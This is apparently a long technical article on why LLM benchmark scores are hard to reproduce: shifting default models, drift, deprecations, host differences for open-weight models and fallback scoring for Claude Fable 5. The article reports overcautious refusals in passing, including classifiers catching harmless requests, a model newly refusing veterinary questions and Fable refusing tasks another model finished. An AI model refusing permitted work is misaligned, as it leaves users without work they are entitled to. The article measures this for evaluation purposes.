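### Empty slots and missing reasoning levels

An agent may have separate slots for the main model, for a background model that does chores such as summarising files, and for a fallback. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 calls per task, 20 to the main model, 78 to the background model and 2 to the fallback. Two teams report running the agent "with Gemini 4 Carbon". The first put Carbon in all three slots. The second filled only the main slot, so the framework's default models handled the other 80 calls. If the second team's score is lower, a reader might blame its prompts or tools when the cause was a cheap default background model.

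Google's hosted Antigravity agent, which writes code, runs it and browses the web, uses a default model when none is specified, and that default has changed. In August 2026 it was Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. Google's *Tính năng mới trong Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a guide to the next model, lists 3.8 Flash as the default. The agent's name in the guide's sample code is still `antigravity-preview-05-2026`, so using a dated agent name did not keep the default model the same.

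In September, Google replaced that agent with `antigravity-preview-09-2026`, which had new tools for searching and editing files. Google then made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model on 12 November. Anyone who compared runs of the default agent from August and late November would have been comparing two models in two harnesses. Setting the model explicitly keeps it fixed, but the harness can still change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon 新功能* tells users who want Argon in the agent to name it in the agent's configuration.

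Default reasoning levels cause similar trouble. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen reason at the "high" level if the user doesn't choose one, according to Releasebot. Gemini 4 Live, a model for voice conversations, defaults to "minimal". If a table lists only model names, part of the difference between two scores could come from these defaults.

Even when a researcher chooses a reasoning level, the service may ignore it. The gateway company APIYI (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash does not support the "minimal" level. Google's native endpoint rejects requests for it. Its OpenAI-compatible endpoint accepts them, ignores the setting and charges for reasoning as usual. A researcher who used the second endpoint to compare "minimal" with the default would run the default both times, find no difference and might conclude that reasoning does not help.

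### How much hosted models drift

The best-known early measurement is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

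The June version of GPT-4 labeled about 99 percent of the numbers composite, an approach that scores roughly 50 percent on such a test regardless of skill. It had also largely stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March version had scored 59.6 percent when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. The reasoning had therefore added 24.4 points to its score, equal to about three quarters of the later decline.

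Critics objected that some of the measured decline reflected the format of the answers. In the coding test, for example, an output had to run directly and pass its tests, so a correct program with extra formatting around it would fail. Chen and colleagues themselves reported more formatting mistakes in June. Format could also produce an apparent improvement. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" before reasoning its way to the correct conclusion, and the scoring counted the initial "No". By June it usually reasoned before answering.

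This criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but a change of format can still break a mixed pipeline. If the next stage accepts only bare code and receives code inside formatting marks, the pipeline fails even though the program is correct. The 2023 study also compared two named versions, so a pipeline that used one of them by its exact name would not have changed in this way.

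Any measurement of drift also has to allow for ordinary randomness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that when the 2023 study asked the same version its questions again, 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the answers changed. Between March and June, 67.6 percent of GPT-4's answers changed on a test that involved counting numbers with a certain property, which is far too many for ordinary randomness to explain. ChatLog, an earlier project that tracked ChatGPT, found smaller changes, mostly less than 5 percent on common benchmarks.

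Recent studies find drift in newer models too. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. It criticises this and similar studies for not stating the smallest change their tests could reliably detect.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's behavior drifted even under a fixed snapshot name. The researchers asked it moral questions in June and again in August, using the same channel and essentially the same prompt template. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one did not change, so a single overall score could have hidden the drift. The model also began refusing two questions about veterinary cases. It had used its reasoning mode in 59 percent of repeated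 trials in June, but in August the researchers could restore its reasoning only with a configuration that used it in every trial. They concluded that the new runs did not replicate the old ones, and recommended recording the collection date and the answers to some fixed test questions.

Faults in the service can have similar effects. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. If a searcher makes five calls per question, each with an independent 16 percent chance of being affected, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent. Faults may cluster in practice, which would lower that figure, but a pipeline with many calls is still more exposed than a single request.

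Rerunning a whole benchmark every day to look for such changes would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper test based on inputs for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If d is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two tokens and T is the temperature, the probability of the first token is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose the tokens start out tied and a small change in the model makes d equal to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, which would take more than 100,000 samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 99.995 percent, so a few samples are enough to detect the change.

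The test sends many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Later it sends those inputs again and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints serving 78 models, and finding the inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. Detecting changes cost about one thirtieth as much as it did using earlier methods with the same access.

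*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities returned with each token and can detect a change as small as a single step of further training, but only some services return these probabilities. The tied-token method needs control of the temperature, but Anthropic's newest API version rejects temperature settings and Google has deprecated them. Neither method shows whether a detected change affects a benchmark score, but researchers could use either to decide when to run the benchmark again.

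### What the providers promise

As of December 2026, the three providers differ in how much notice they give and in what happens to a retired name.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice for generally available models | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | At least 60 days | No minimum in its naming terms |
| Notice for preview models | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | At least 60 days if publicly released | At least 2 weeks |
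| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail with a "not found" error | Fail or go to a newer model |

In its current terms, Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". On 18 September 2026, the company said it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. On 2 November, it gave 29 days' notice that it would redirect 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. In the release notes, Google announced the deprecation and redirection of Gemini 3.7 Flash on the same day.

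Earlier in 2026, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before any change to the model behind a "latest" alias. On 20 July it limited that promise to breaking changes, as Tech Dev Notes recorded. A new model that accepts the same requests but gives different answers might not count as breaking, but it could invalidate a benchmark comparison.

Retirement rules can differ between platforms that serve the same model. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud blocks new access to a stable model a month before its retirement date and makes the model inaccessible after that date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service set their own retirement dates for Claude models. A report that names a Claude snapshot should therefore also name the platform.

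An undated OpenAI or Anthropic model name may stop working when the dated snapshot it points to is retired. On 30 November, Anthropic retired both `claude-sonnet-4-5` and the dated version it pointed to. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether OpenAI's `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its August 2025 snapshot shut down. OpenAI lists both the undated name and the snapshot for shutdown on 11 December.

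OpenAI's recommended replacements also change. A reply in that thread quoted GPT-5.5 as the replacement for the first GPT-5 snapshot, but OpenAI now recommends `gpt-6.1-sol`. Two teams that followed the official advice a few months apart could have replaced the same model with different ones.

Google's redirects keep a customer service chatbot working, but an error is usually better for a benchmark because it prevents a new model's score from appearing under an old model's name. A provider could let users choose between a redirect and an error when they make a request.

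Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let users specify an exact version, keep it available long enough for most comparisons, and assure users of both. They knew of no provider that did all of this. Until one does, they recommend that authors report the approximate version and the date of each run. Readers can use these details to identify runs that may have used different systems, although matching details don't prove that the systems were the same.

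Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers who are still studying it lose access. It has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date.

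## The same open-weight model on different hosts: gpt-oss and Kimi

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its provider can't swap in a different one under the same name, as it can with a closed model. But most people who benchmark a large open-weight model send their requests to a host, which chooses the software, numerical precision and length limits. These choices can change a score by more than the leads that Zoom and Poetiq announced as records.

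In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on eleven hosts. It used the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions, and ran it 32 times on each host with the reasoning effort set to "high". Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, gives the median scores and an update from 20 August:

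| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3 |

The median run got 28 of the 30 questions right on the best hosts and 11 on CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed versions of models. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's problem came from an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. That version ignored the requested reasoning effort and used "medium" for every request. Two teams using the same settings could therefore have tested gpt-oss-120b on Azure about a week apart and published scores that differed by 13 points.

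By September the gap between hosts had narrowed considerably, according to *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), a post for the gateway company OpenRouter. Clark says this is because hosts need time after a release to refine their software. Epoch AI likewise found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Independent benchmark teams want to test a model as soon as it comes out, which is when its hosts differ most.

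### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

A year later, hosts still differed on harder tests. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which measures how much of a model's accuracy each endpoint (one host's service for one model) preserves. The company first runs the official weights on its own machines, with the precision and settings the model's developer recommends, and counts the accuracy of this reference deployment as 100 percent.

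Each endpoint then takes three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 25 questions about long documents. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the endpoint's accuracies and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the reference's, the index is:

index = 100 × (a₁/r₁ + a₂/r₂ + a₃/r₃) / 3

The first edition covered three models. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on the tool-calling tasks, compared with 37 percent for the reference. If such a host matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be 86.5, even though it completed only 59 percent as many tool-calling tasks as the reference. A developer choosing a host for the searcher in a mixed pipeline should therefore check both the index and the tool-calling score.

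The main problem with GLM-5.2 was short output limits, which cut off responses before the model finished reasoning. The endpoints with the shortest limits scored half the reference score or less on the exam questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

Artificial Analysis considers an endpoint to be at parity if the 95 percent confidence interval around its score includes 100. The interval reflects the variation between repeated runs of both the endpoint and the reference. An endpoint at 95 ± 6 would be at parity, but one at 95 ± 3 would not. Parity therefore means only that the test found no clear difference, and an endpoint with erratic results can reach it more easily than a consistent one. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the company has since raised the number of runs on the long-document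 test from 10 to 25. This narrows the intervals, so an endpoint could lose its parity label without having changed. The newer version also describes reference deployments for several more models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

### How a host changes a model's answers

Quantization means storing a model's parameters at lower precision. 120 billion parameters take up 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only about 60 at 4 bits, so the host needs fewer chips. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. In a simple scheme, the software divides the parameters into small groups, gives each group a scale, and rounds every parameter to the nearest available multiple of that scale. With a scale of 0.1, a parameter of 0.237 becomes 0.2. These rounding errors slightly change the model's scores for each possible next token. When two tokens are nearly tied, the model may write a different one than it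 would have at full precision, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

A host that runs a model at low precision may be running it as it was released. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), OpenAI's guide for hosts, explains that OpenAI released most of the model's parameters only in a 4-bit format. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), another OpenRouter post, reports that quantization alone had no measurable effect on the quality of tool calls. OpenRouter does business with these hosts and has an interest in defending them, but it also publishes their error rates. Moonshot tests hosts on long mathematical answers because short benchmarks can hide the damage from quantization. The two positions are compatible, since small errors have many more chances to affect a long answer.

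Faulty conversation templates can do more harm. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, so the host uses a template to combine the user's messages, the tool descriptions and any earlier replies into one text, with special markers between them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called harmony, and Kundel warns that a host that converts requests to this format incorrectly will get worse tool calls at the very least.

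vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces such faults in Kimi K2. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The downloaded model running on vLLM produced only 218 valid ones. The main cause was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template's code explicitly declares, and Kimi's code did not declare the setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn. The model therefore continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. In addition, vLLM converted empty messages into lists, and the template copied the raw code for those lists into the prompt.

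The last fault was in the parser, the program that turns the model's text into a structured tool call. Kimi identifies each call by an ID such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`. The parser split IDs at the full stop, so it discarded calls whose IDs had none. The model tended to make this mistake when the conversation contained earlier calls in another system's format, which could easily happen in a mixed pipeline. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming all earlier calls before the model receives them.

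After the template fixes, vLLM produced 1,007 valid tool calls out of 1,325. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks these with a component that restricts which tokens the model can produce, and vLLM had no equivalent. The official service therefore includes corrections that are not part of the published weights.

A host can also lose the model's reasoning between tool calls. The gpt-oss models can call a tool partway through their reasoning. The host should return that reasoning with the call, and the harness should send both back with the tool's result. Otherwise the model has to continue without its earlier plan. In the question about the two rulers, it might interpret "Emperor Caesar" as Julius Caesar, look up Emperor Wu's birth year, and then look up Augustus because the earlier interpretation was lost. Kundel notes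 that hosts have not agreed on a name for the field that holds the reasoning. Some call it `reasoning` and others `reasoning_content`, so a harness that works with one host may lose the reasoning on another without an error message.

Sampling settings such as temperature and top-p cause further differences when a request leaves them out. Top-p restricts the choice of each token to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Moonshot traced many reports of odd Kimi scores to wrong values for these settings, and its service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. Benchmark software also has its own defaults. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 in four programs that run the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond.

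Finally, a host may allow less text than the model needs. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, so it had to leave out hosts with lower limits. Other hosts cut off answers below their advertised limit, and some returned errors because they were receiving too many requests. In this comparison, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, so errors from an overloaded host lowered the model's score. For its public leaderboard, it normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score.

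### How Moonshot and OpenAI test hosts

Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6 so that users could distinguish a weak model from a faulty host. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks. The first confirms that the host enforces the required sampling settings, and a host must pass it before the benchmarks begin. Three of the benchmarks come with settings and official scores, all at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95:

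| Benchmark | What it checks | Maximum tokens | Moonshot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Basic image handling, in about five minutes | 16,384 | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Preparation of varied images | 65,536 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, average of 32 runs | Long answers, where memory bugs and quantization damage appear | 98,304 | 98.4 |

The fifth check covers tool calls, and the last is the programming benchmark SWE-Bench, which Moonshot has not included in the released package. A full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

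The tool-call check sends a host a fixed set of requests and compares its decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own service. Precision is the share of the host's calls for which Moonshot's service also made one. Recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The check combines them in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the repaired vLLM test, precision was 82.0 percent and recall 85.2 percent, giving an F1 of 83.6 percent. Schema accuracy, the share of calls with a valid structure, was 76.0 percent. None of these figures measures whether a call was useful. Because the model samples its answers, two runs on Moonshot's own service would presumably disagree on some requests too, so a score below 100 does not prove that a host has a fault. Some early results were too low for sampling alone to explain. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and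 colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot's finding that some hosts of Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity.

OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss begins with a quicker check, a script that makes a series of tool-calling requests several times each. A good host should produce no invalid requests and score over 90 percent on both pass@k, which counts a task as passed if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently 95 percent of the time and k is 5, pass@k is nearly 100 percent but pass^k is only 77 percent. Pass^k is therefore much better for detecting a host that fails occasionally.

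Kundel calls this script a smoke test and also recommends running full benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem on AIME, 8 on GPQA and one on the medical benchmark HealthBench. The results should be "similar" to OpenAI's published scores, but Kundel does not specify how similar, so a host with a small but real loss of accuracy could still pass.

### Gateways, pinning and "exacto"

Testing one host is not enough if a gateway spreads the benchmark over several. When a request includes tools, OpenRouter by default ranks the model's hosts by speed, tool-call errors and benchmark results, then tries the better ones first. Oliva writes that the company recalculates the rankings about every five minutes. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation confirms that the preferred host can change mid-session, even between two calls for the same question.

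Even when each question takes a single call, the score depends on how the gateway divides the questions among hosts. Suppose one host scores 93.3 percent and another 80.0 percent, as in the first AIME results. If the gateway sends 60 percent of the questions to the better host, the expected score is 88.0 percent. If it sends 90 percent there on another day, the expected score is 92.0 percent, although neither host has changed.

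Adding `:exacto` to a model's name on OpenRouter does not tie requests to one host. In October 2025 the suffix restricted requests for five models to a hand-picked group of hosts with accurate tool calls. Clark cautioned that the choice was not a judgement of the hosts' general quality. Since March 2026 OpenRouter has by default selected hosts for requests with tools using an automatic ranking, and the suffix applies the same ranking to other requests.

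This is a sensible default for a product. Oliva reports that it reduced the rate of faulty tool calls for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 from roughly 8 percent to about 1 percent. If a task needs ten tool-calling requests and errors are independent, the chance of completing all ten without a fault rises from 43 to 90 percent. For a benchmark, however, it is a drawback because the mix of hosts can differ between runs.

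OpenRouter avoids this in its own benchmarks by pinning each run to one endpoint and allowing no fallback. Every request then goes to one known company, and if that company fails, the run records an error instead of another host's answer. But the host can still change its software, as Azure did, or run one model in more than one way. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored endpoints over time and found that stability differed substantially within single hosts as well as between them.

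### Testing whether a host runs the claimed model

A user who suspects a host can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical test. In their main experiments, the tester asks both systems to continue the same 25 passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. The similarity of two continuations is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The tester then calculates:

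D = average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the host's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If the averages are 12, 14 and 11, D is 12 + 14 − 22, or 4. If both samples come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times, recalculating D each time. In trials with known changes, such as quantization or hidden watermarks, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent.

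Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company, but the team did not share its results with any host before publication. A difference in distribution does not necessarily mean a lower score. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance between distributions explained about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences.

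Later work found that hidden prompts can also make Gao's test flag a model as different. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of input tokens that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the number that the official templates should produce. The numbers differed for 44 percent of the endpoints, in some cases because the host had added its own instructions. The researchers then added three kinds of system message to five models without changing the weights. Gao's test flagged the model as different in 10 of the 15 cases, sometimes when they had added only a single space.

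Their alternative offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three ways to send an email, and records which it picks. It raised one false alarm in the same 15 cases and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Someone auditing a host for fraud would prefer this test, but someone running a benchmark might prefer the more sensitive one, because a hidden prompt can change a score even when the weights are correct.

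The largest recent audit suggests that outright model substitution is uncommon on OpenRouter. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird", since each model tends to repeat its own unusual choices. With forty answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5 percent of trials. In October 2026, Parikh pinned requests to 96 endpoints that claimed to serve 13 open-weight models, and 92 matched the claimed model.

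One of the other four was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. It usually identified itself as Gemma. On three test messages, the host billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, which exactly match Gemma's counts, while other hosts billed 15, 40 and 21 for Maverick. The host replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. The endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October.

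On the day of the audit, four of ten Maverick requests sent without pinning went to that endpoint. At that rate, a question that needed five calls would have had a 92 percent chance of including at least one answer from Gemma. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten requests.

An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2 instead. Its answers were consistent with K2.5 running with reasoning switched off, a mode in which other hosts' versions of K2.5 also resembled K2. The remaining two cases are unresolved. Of the 92 endpoints that did match, 18 still differed measurably from other hosts of the same model. One reason is that hosts differ in how often the model reasons. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, eleven reasoned on almost every call, three never did, and one did on 38 percent of calls. These hosts could all be running the named weights and still get different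 benchmark scores.

### What to archive along with the weights

Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it after every host has dropped it, while with a closed model they depend on the provider for access. But the faults described above show that the weights alone are not enough to recreate a result.

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact revision of the weights, tokenizer and template | Moonshot repaired Kimi K2's template without changing its weights |
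| The serving software, with any patches | Azure's old version of vLLM ignored the reasoning effort |
| Launch settings, including precision, parser and context length | They can change tool calls or cut off long inputs |
| The type and number of chips, and how the software divides the model among them | They change the order of calculations and therefore the rounding |
| Sampling settings, reasoning effort and output limit for every request | Defaults differ between hosts and between benchmark programs |
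| The harness, including how it returns reasoning and counts errors | The model may lose its plan, or an overloaded server may look like a weak model |

Artificial Analysis publishes much of this for its reference deployments. Its entry for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lists the chips, launch settings, weights revision and a digest that identifies the exact software package. Its entry for Kimi K3 lists no weights revision and identifies the package only by the tag `kimi-k3`. The package's maintainers can move a tag to a newer version, as a provider can with an alias, so researchers should save the package itself.

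They should also test the copy before relying on it, because *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized model files in public registries that do not work at all.

Even with a complete archive, you can't reproduce every answer word for word. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely token. They propose comparing a host's answer, token by token, with that of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. More than 98 percent of tokens matched when both sides ran the model correctly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly.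 The method works only if the host discloses its seed or the requests use a temperature of 0.

Archived weights don't include a host's private software, so they may not reproduce a score measured on that host. Researchers who want a repeatable result should run the benchmark on their own deployment from the start. This can be expensive, since the reference deployment of Kimi K3 uses eight high-end graphics processors. A cheaper option is to run a sample of the questions on both the host and the archived copy while the host still offers the model, and publish the difference in scores.

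## One model name, two models answering: scoring Claude Fable 5 with fallback

When Claude Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026, its provider announced that a second model would answer some requests. Safety classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse, screened every request, and Claude Opus 4.8 could answer the ones they flagged. Evaluators had to decide whether to count Opus's answers in Fable's score. On one benchmark of the later Fable 5.1, the score is either 10.7 or 41.8 percent, depending on that decision.

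Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model both come from Anthropic, so together they are not a mixed pipeline. But the same scoring problem arises when a gateway fails over to another provider's model during a run, and evaluators have published much more about Fable than about such failovers.

### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic initially gave, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train a competing model). Anthropic tuned them cautiously, so they also caught harmless requests, but it reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

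Anthropic's API, which most evaluators used, returned a refusal unless the evaluator had enabled the fallback to Opus. Anthropic's apps and its coding agent Claude Code, which some evaluators used as their harness, switched to Opus automatically. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anyone who saved only the answers could not tell which model had written them.

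Today the apps show a notice and label the answer with the model's name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching.

The API returns a refusal as a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason, so a harness that checks only for errors may treat it as a blank answer. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation harness, Inspect, warns that a refusal typically scores zero and looks just like a genuine failure. Inspect can raise an error instead. It can also enable Anthropic's fallback, but on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms it ignores that setting and gives a warning. The same command can therefore produce an Opus answer on one platform and a refusal on another.

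When the fallback runs, the API response names the model that answered and marks the point where it took over. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes several details that can still mislead an evaluator:

- After one fallback, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour. These responses have no takeover marker, so counting markers underestimates the fallback share.
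- In a streamed response, which arrives piece by piece, the classifier may stop Fable partway through. The opening event has already named Fable, although another model finishes the answer.
- If the fallback model is too busy, the API returns the refusal. A heavily loaded run can therefore have more refusals than a quiet one.

At launch, one safeguard gave evaluators no model switch to record. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's plan to invisibly limit Fable's help with developing frontier language models, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic replaced this with a visible classifier by 11 June. Evaluators who tested Fable before the change could not have identified the affected answers from their logs.

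### Three rules for one set of answers

An evaluator can count the fallback model's answer, count the task as a failure, or exclude the task. Let f be the share of tasks on which the fallback model answered, a the first model's score on the tasks it answered itself, and b the fallback model's score on the rest. If the evaluator counts the fallback answers, the score is:

S = (1 − f)a + fb

Counting those tasks as failures removes the second term and leaves (1 − f)a. Excluding them leaves a.

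Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough figures to work out all three. The company ran SRE Bench, which covers site reliability engineering (keeping software services running), with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. They assisted on 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90 percent with their help and 10.69 percent if assisted tasks counted as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 passed tasks, so Fable passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and the fallback-assisted runs passed 32 of 195. Therefore f is 0.744, a is 0.418 and b is 0.164:

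S = 0.256 × 0.418 + 0.744 × 0.164 = 0.229

The same calculation works for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a computer's command line, where far fewer tasks needed a fallback.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
| Fallback-assisted tasks | 195 | 23 |
| Score with fallback answers counted | 22.9 | 85.0 |
| Score with those tasks as failures | 10.7 | 79.0 |
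| Score with those tasks excluded | 41.8 | 86.5 |

The 41.8 percent is comparable with another model's score on the same 67 tasks, but not with its score on all 262, because the tasks left by the classifiers are not a random sample.

Excluding refused tasks can hide a practical difference between models. Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 scenarios that both had completed. Fable scored 92.9 and Opus 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 scenarios that Fable refused and Opus finished. If those count as zeros for Fable, its score falls to 90.3. Opus would then be ahead, provided it did about as well on those 26 as on the others.

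The formula also assumes that one model handled each task. LatchBio, which tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of refusals came after the model had started work. In the median such case, Fable had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. A fallback model that takes over at that point may benefit from Fable's work or inherit its mistakes, so b measures the two models' joint performance.

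### What the evaluators chose

Artificial Analysis (2026) included the fallback answers in Fable 5's scores. Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8 percent of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, and Fable 5 ranked first with 64.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, the fallback rate was 9 percent and the score was 53 percent, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8 alone. If Opus got about 45 percent of the flagged questions right, close to its overall rate, counting all the flagged questions as failures would have reduced the score to 49 percent.

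When Opus is both the fallback and the model Fable is compared with, Opus answers the flagged questions either way, so they add nothing to the difference between the two scores. Fable's lead comes entirely from the other 91 percent of questions. A 7-point lead overall therefore means a lead of 7 / 0.91, or 7.7 points, on the questions Fable answered itself.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models had produced about 4 percent of output tokens. The June figure was a share of tasks, not tokens, so comparing the two doesn't show that the fallback rate halved. For example, if 8 of 100 tasks fall back and use 5,000 tokens each, while the other 92 use 10,000 each, the fallback share is 8 percent of tasks but only 4.2 percent of tokens. The formula requires the share of tasks, at least when every task counts equally. Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent is a share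 of sessions, a third measure.

Vals AI published Fable 5's scores under two rules, one that counted Opus's answers when Fable refused and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On Vals AI's main index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points (75.14 and 74.92 percent). The Batch reported that on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable from 93.18 percent and second place to 55.56 percent and 94th place. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA among the benchmarks that the fallback affected most.

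The two GPQA scores also imply that Fable was at least 89 percent accurate on the questions it answered. Opus's correct answers account for the 37.6-point difference between them, so at least 37.6 percent of the questions went to Opus and Fable answered at most 62.4 percent. It answered 55.56 percent of all the questions correctly. A reader who saw only the 94th place would badly underestimate Fable's knowledge of science.

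Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic tasks, separated the tasks Fable handled alone from those in which Opus took part. Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8 percent and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8 percent. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks in which Opus took part and 22.0 percent overall.

These figures are not quite consistent. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35 percent of tasks. With f at 0.35, the formula gives a combined rate of 21.0 percent, while a rate of 22.0 percent would require f to be about 0.15. Rounding can't explain so large a difference, so the published rates probably don't all cover the same tasks.

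ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic required 30-day retention of everything sent to the model, and ARC Prize did not want its private puzzles retained. The score is therefore missing because of the terms of access, not the classifiers.

### BridgeMind's July rerun

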